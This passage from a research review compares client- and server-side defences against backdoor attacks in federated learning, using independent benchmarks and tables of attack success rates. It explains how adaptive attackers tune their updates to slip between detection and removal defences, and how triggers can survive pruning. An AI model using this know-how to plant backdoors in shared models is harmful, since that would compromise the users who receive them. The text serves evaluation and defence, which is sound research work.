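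| Fine-tuning after pruning (Wu and colleagues) | About ten rounds of training, once (counted) | Receives and sends ten models | Same as for training |
| Removing extreme weights (Wu and colleagues) | None; the server reads one layer and checks accuracy about ten times (counted) | None | Nothing special |
| Trigger search and patching (Molina-Coronado) | About 7 to 40 times ordinary training per round, plus patching once (counted) | None | Preferably a graphics card |
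| FedBAP | About six times ordinary training per round in the second half, plus one trigger search (counted) | Sends and receives one mask, sends one number per round | Preferably a graphics card |
| FL-WBC | A few per cent more per round (counted) | None | Memory for another copy of the model |
| *ProtegoFed* | 12.8 s, once (measured) | Sends and receives 64 KB | Graphics card for language models |
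| FL-PBM (Wehbi and colleagues) | Less than ten forward passes in total if the data stay the same (counted) | None | Enclave on every client |

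## How the defences fare in independent tests

Most results so far come from the researchers who designed each defence, and who also chose the attacks, settings and competing methods. Later tests by other researchers were often less favourable, but few cover client-side defences.

### Retests of client-side defences

BaFFLe detected every attack in its designers' main tests but did much worse in tests by two other groups, Rieger and colleagues and Zhang, Xue and colleagues. Both groups were comparing BaFFLe with defences of their own and tested it under less favourable conditions than its designers had.

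Fang and Chen tested whether federated defences neutralise backdoors in practice. Three attacks survived pruning and extreme-weight removal, and the two steps lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points in Wu and colleagues' own test. Part of the larger drop may come from removing extreme weights repeatedly.

*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (2024) also casts doubt on pruning. Its attack places the backdoor in redundant neurons, and pruning, differential privacy and robust averaging all failed to stop it. One possible reason pruning failed, even though it should be good at removing redundant neurons, is that these neurons need not be dormant. If two neurons respond to the same feature, the model can do without either one, but both are active on clean data, so pruning the least active neurons would keep them.

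FLIP's results depend on the attack. On Fashion-MNIST, Yan and colleagues found that FLIP reduced the average success rate of BadNets to 1.2%, but CerP, an attack by colluding clients, still succeeded 100% of the time. They too were comparing FLIP with their own method.

The two broadest independent tests, *BackFed* and *Hammer and Anvil*, include neither CrowdGuard nor FLAIN. The evidence for these two defences therefore comes mainly from their designers.

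### Many attacks in one benchmark

Dao and colleagues built BackFed because researchers had tested attacks and defences under such different conditions that nobody could compare the results. BackFed puts 14 attacks and 17 defences in one program, with common datasets, models and measures.

In the CIFAR-10 test, the server trains a model for 2,000 rounds without attackers, to an accuracy of 74%. It then trains for 300 rounds with the defence on, so the model can adjust. During the next 300 rounds, whenever the server selects a malicious client, that client poisons 20 of the 64 images in each of its training batches. The attack then stops, and training continues for 300 more rounds to measure how long the backdoor lasts.

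Only one of the 17 defences in BackFed (Dao et al.) runs on the clients, and the results published in July 2025 cover only server-side defences. BackFed describes LeadFL, FL-WBC, FLIP and local differential privacy but gives no figures for them, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the good results reported for LeadFL.

The server-side results still show how strongly a defence's apparent quality depends on the attack. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent. For repeated attacks, the rates are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging.

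| Defence | Fixed patch, one round | Fixed patch, repeated | Distributed trigger, repeated | A3FL, repeated | IBA, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 58.2 | 37.8 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Cap on update length | 0.0 | 48.9 | 9.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 31.9 | 100.0 |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.4 | 64.5 | 60.8 |

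The trimmed mean almost completely stopped the single-round scaled attack, but did worse than no defence against repeated poisoning. Krum did better against repeated poisoning than against the single-round attack. Testing only one of these attack patterns could therefore favour either defence, depending on the pattern chosen. BaFFLe's main tests, for example, covered only scaled updates.

Averages over the last rounds can also hide earlier rounds in which an attack succeeded. With the robust learning rate, the fixed-patch attack succeeded 11.3% of the time at the end but reached 100% in at least one earlier round. A user who received the model in that round would have received a fully working backdoor. On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, the same defence stopped most attacks, but a model trained with it from the start reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

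A defence can also achieve low attack success by rejecting updates indiscriminately. BackdoorIndicator, a detector that trains a harmless test task into the global model and looks for its effect on the updates, held A3FL's attack success to 17.2%. (This contradicts Dao and colleagues' statement that A3FL and IBA defeated all the detectors, with attack success between 60% and 100%.) But only 12.9% of the updates it flagged were malicious, about the same as the 15% a server would get by flagging every update in rounds with an attacker. In FEMNIST rounds without attackers, BackdoorIndicator wrongly flagged 99.1% of the updates.

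### When the attack is the problem

A test of a defence is informative only if the attack works without it. The distributed trigger on FEMNIST succeeded 0.2% of the time with plain averaging, so every defence appeared to stop it. Earlier work had reported that this attack was stronger than a fixed patch, but all the attackers there took part in the same rounds. Dao and colleagues had the server pick clients at random, which disrupted this coordination.

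Neurotoxin's effectiveness also depends on whether the malicious clients all train on the same data. When each uses different data, their updates point in different directions and the backdoor fades sooner. In Molina-Coronado's tests on IID data, Neurotoxin succeeded at most 10.2% of the time without any defence, so stopping it there is weak evidence that client-side patching works.

Some attacks look stronger than they are. Dao and colleagues found bugs in the official code of several attacks that inflated their reported success. Many add the trigger after the program has normalised the image, although in real use the trigger has to be in the image from the start. A3FL's code also allowed trigger values between −2 and 2. When Dao and colleagues limited them to between 0 and 1, the attack became much weaker. (They describe the limited values as normalised, but the usual normalisation of CIFAR-10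 images gives values between about −2 and 2. The range from 0 to 1 applies to the original pixels.)

FLIP had no effect on A3FL in Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, but if they used the official code, FLIP may do better against a version of the attack that could occur in practice.

Attacks that optimise their triggers also make defences harder to evaluate. In BackFed's tests on CIFAR-10, such triggers worked up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned the model, because they exploit features the model has learned from ordinary images. A client could therefore remove the whole backdoor and still measure a high attack success rate. Papers should report the trigger's success rate on a clean model, because only the increase over that rate is due to the backdoor.

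### Why one kind of defence may not be enough

BackFed's attackers know neither the server's defence nor the honest clients' updates. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes an attacker that knows the server's defence and all its settings, and sees every honest update of the round before sending its own. The paper justifies this unrealistic attacker with an argument from cryptography, that a system which withstands the strongest opponent also withstands weaker ones.

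Their theory describes a backdoor by how far the average malicious update lies from the average honest one:

$$\delta=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{honest}}]-\mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{malicious}}]\,\big\|_2$$

Outlier detection and robust averaging work best when δ is large, because the malicious updates then stand out or run into a limit. Removal methods, such as pruning and fine-tuning, work best when δ is small, because they can then erase the backdoor without changing the model much. If detection stops everything above δ₁ and removal erases everything below δ₂, an attacker can succeed only in the range

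$$\delta_2<\delta<\delta_1$$

Suppose the server rejects deviations above 4 and fine-tuning removes those below 3. An attacker who knows both limits would aim for 3.5. If better fine-tuning raised its limit from 3 to 5, every deviation would be either rejected or removed. Combining two methods that only remove small deviations would still leave the model open to large ones.

Fenaux and colleagues tested this by adding a removal step to existing server-side defences. The server fine-tunes the model on 2,000 clean images, starting with a high learning rate and capping gradient length to keep training stable. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, averaged over three runs. Each pair of figures gives main-task accuracy and then attack success rate, in percent. FLAME groups updates by direction, caps their length and adds noise. Multi-Metrics combines three distance measures and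 keeps the 30% of updates with the best scores. Median of means averages the updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages.

| Server-side defence | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | Alone, 8 malicious | With fine-tuning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 84.6 / 100.0 | 82.2 / 98.7 with 8 malicious |
| FLAME | 2 | 80.1 / 98.3 | 74.9 / 13.7 with 8 malicious |
| Krum | 1 | 79.9 / 100.0 | 76.0 / 26.9 with 8 malicious |
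| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 78.6 / 99.3 | 79.6 / 35.5 with 8 malicious |
| Cap on update length | 1 | 86.3 / 100.0 | 83.5 / 67.9 with 4 malicious |
| Median of means | 2 | 84.3 / 100.0 | 79.1 / 84.7 with 2 malicious |

One malicious client was enough to break the assumption behind each single defence. Krum relies on the most central update being honest, but the attack success rate against it was 97.3%. Capping the length of updates relies on short updates doing little harm, but the rate was 90.5%. Fine-tuning relies on the backdoor being weakly embedded, and the rate was 87.5%, although the same fine-tuning had removed an ordinary BadNets backdoor.

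Combining the two kinds of defence helped a great deal in three cases. Fenaux and colleagues call these combinations "undefeated", but they appear to count a defence as broken only when the attack succeeds more than half the time. With Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning, more than a third of triggered images still received the attacker's label. The combination with FLAME gave the strongest protection but left accuracy almost ten points below that of the undefended model, which is more than a minimal loss.

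The results were similar on moderately non-IID data, where attack success was 12.6% to 37.9%, and on MNIST, where it was 11.7% to 37.1%. Attacks not designed for the defence succeeded less than 4.1% of the time, except for model replacement, which reached 21.7% against the combination with Krum.

A single distance is also a rough description of a backdoor, because it does not show which weights the attacker changed. The argument in *FL-WBC* implies that fine-tuning on clean data hardly affects weights that clean data do not activate, even if the attacker has moved them only a little. Two backdoors with the same δ could therefore differ greatly in how easily a defender can remove them.

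### What this means for defences on the client

CrowdGuard and BaFFLe detect suspicious models, so Fenaux and colleagues' theory predicts that they would miss small deviations. Client-side patching and the pruning vote remove backdoors, so they should have trouble with large deviations. Combining a detector with a removal method seems the obvious next step, but neither *BackFed* nor *Hammer and Anvil* tests such a combination on the client side.

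Fenaux and colleagues predict that the method of Wu and colleagues, which they call "Fine-tune & Prune", will fail because both steps are removal methods, but they did not test it. Their description also omits the final step, in which the server removes extreme weights. A strongly embedded backdoor might well contain such weights, so this step could make the method somewhat more effective than they predict. Fang and Chen's results give a better reason to doubt the method.

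Fenaux and colleagues broke only seven of the 13 defences by experiment. For the other six, including MARS, they infer failure from the results for similar methods. Breaking FLAME on MNIST took eight malicious clients, contrary to their statement that four are always enough.

A defender could reply that no real attacker sees every honest update in advance. Enclaves or secure aggregation would hide these updates from malicious clients, if they work as intended. An attacker who knows the updates and the rule can also calculate how a server will judge a model, but CrowdGuard validates models on clients, so its verdict also depends on the honest clients' data, which even Fenaux and colleagues' attacker does not have. This is probably why attackers who imitated honest hidden-layer outputs did not fool CrowdGuard. It is still unknown whether this would protect CrowdGuard against an attacker with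 all the honest updates, since those updates reveal something about the data.

The fine-tuning step also suits clients because it needs clean data, which a server usually lacks. The 2,000 images used in these tests were fewer than the average client held, so an honest client with examples of every class could fine-tune its own copy. It could stop when accuracy peaked, which in these tests was also the best stopping point that kept attack success below 50%. In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, by contrast, the backdoor returned while accuracy improved, because malicious clients took part in the fine-tuning.

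### Small images and missing measurements

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, according to its introduction. The conclusion says 73% were tested only on these, which is less plausible because most papers used three datasets. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs.

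About 58% of the papers reviewed considered an adaptive attacker, although the review's introduction says defences are "almost never" tested this way. Only about 5% reported running times, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

The review also includes nearly 2,800 successful experiments with 15 defences, which show how badly results can transfer between datasets. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift kept attack success at or below 1% while preserving reasonable accuracy (between 66% and 80%). On CIFAR-100, it left the model with 12.6% accuracy even without an attack. The experiments were not federated, so they do not measure the effects of non-IID data or averaging.

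Abad, Krček and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several look worse than they are. But someone protecting a new model faces much the same difficulty, because they cannot tune the defence against a trigger they don't know.

Most of the client-side defences have been tested mainly on images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels. Exceptions include ProtegoFed's language models and ARGUS's test with 200 image classes. According to the review, Neural Cleanse and two similar detectors that search for triggers found successful BadNets attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks, which leave the training labels correct. FLIP and client-side patching rely on much the same kind of search, so they may have the same weakness.

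### Training settings, attackers and chance

Even the clients' ordinary training settings can determine the outcome of a test. *DROP* (2025) compares server-side defences under ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of local passes. With no defence, the attack succeeds at least 85% of the time under every combination. FLAME did reasonably well with some combinations but failed against attacks that used low learning rates. Many papers on defences give few or no details of these settings.

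Client-side defences are probably at least as sensitive, because they work through local training. In the earlier example with a second derivative of 50 and a learning rate of 0.01, ten training steps left about 0.1% of the attacker's change to a weight. With a learning rate of 0.001, they would leave 60%. Dao and colleagues found that a higher server learning rate helps the attack take hold sooner but also helps the model recover sooner once the attack stops.

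The share of malicious clients is similarly hard to interpret when clients differ in size. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tests federated fine-tuning that weights clients by their number of examples. Three malicious clients out of ten held 34.3% of the data and achieved 21.9% backdoor success. In a separate label-flipping test, a single malicious client had 31 relevant examples, and its success rate stayed at 0.6%, the same as without an attack. If a paper reported only that 10% of clients were malicious, readers could not tell that the attacker had too little data to succeed.

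"Non-IID" covers an equally wide range. Dao and colleagues found papers that used Dirichlet settings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With ten classes, each class makes up an average of 10% of a client's data, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points at 0.2, 12 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. If every client has just one class, as in CrowdGuard's hardest test, it is 30 points. BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests and the separate non-IID test of Fenaux and colleagues used 0.5, so good results in those tests do not show that a defence works for hospitals that treat entirely different conditions.

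BackFed also simulates a fixed set of clients, whereas real devices join, leave and run out of memory. Dao and colleagues list the fixed set of clients among the benchmark's limitations, along with its lack of medical data. Unreliable clients matter most for defences that depend on votes.

Finally, some results may be due to chance. When Abad, Krček and colleagues repeated one test ten times for each defence, accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half. A defence that fails in 30% of training runs would still succeed in a single run 70% of the time, and in three runs out of three 34% of the time. Ten runs would reveal at least one failure 97% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points in attack success between two client-side methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better if each result comes from a single run.
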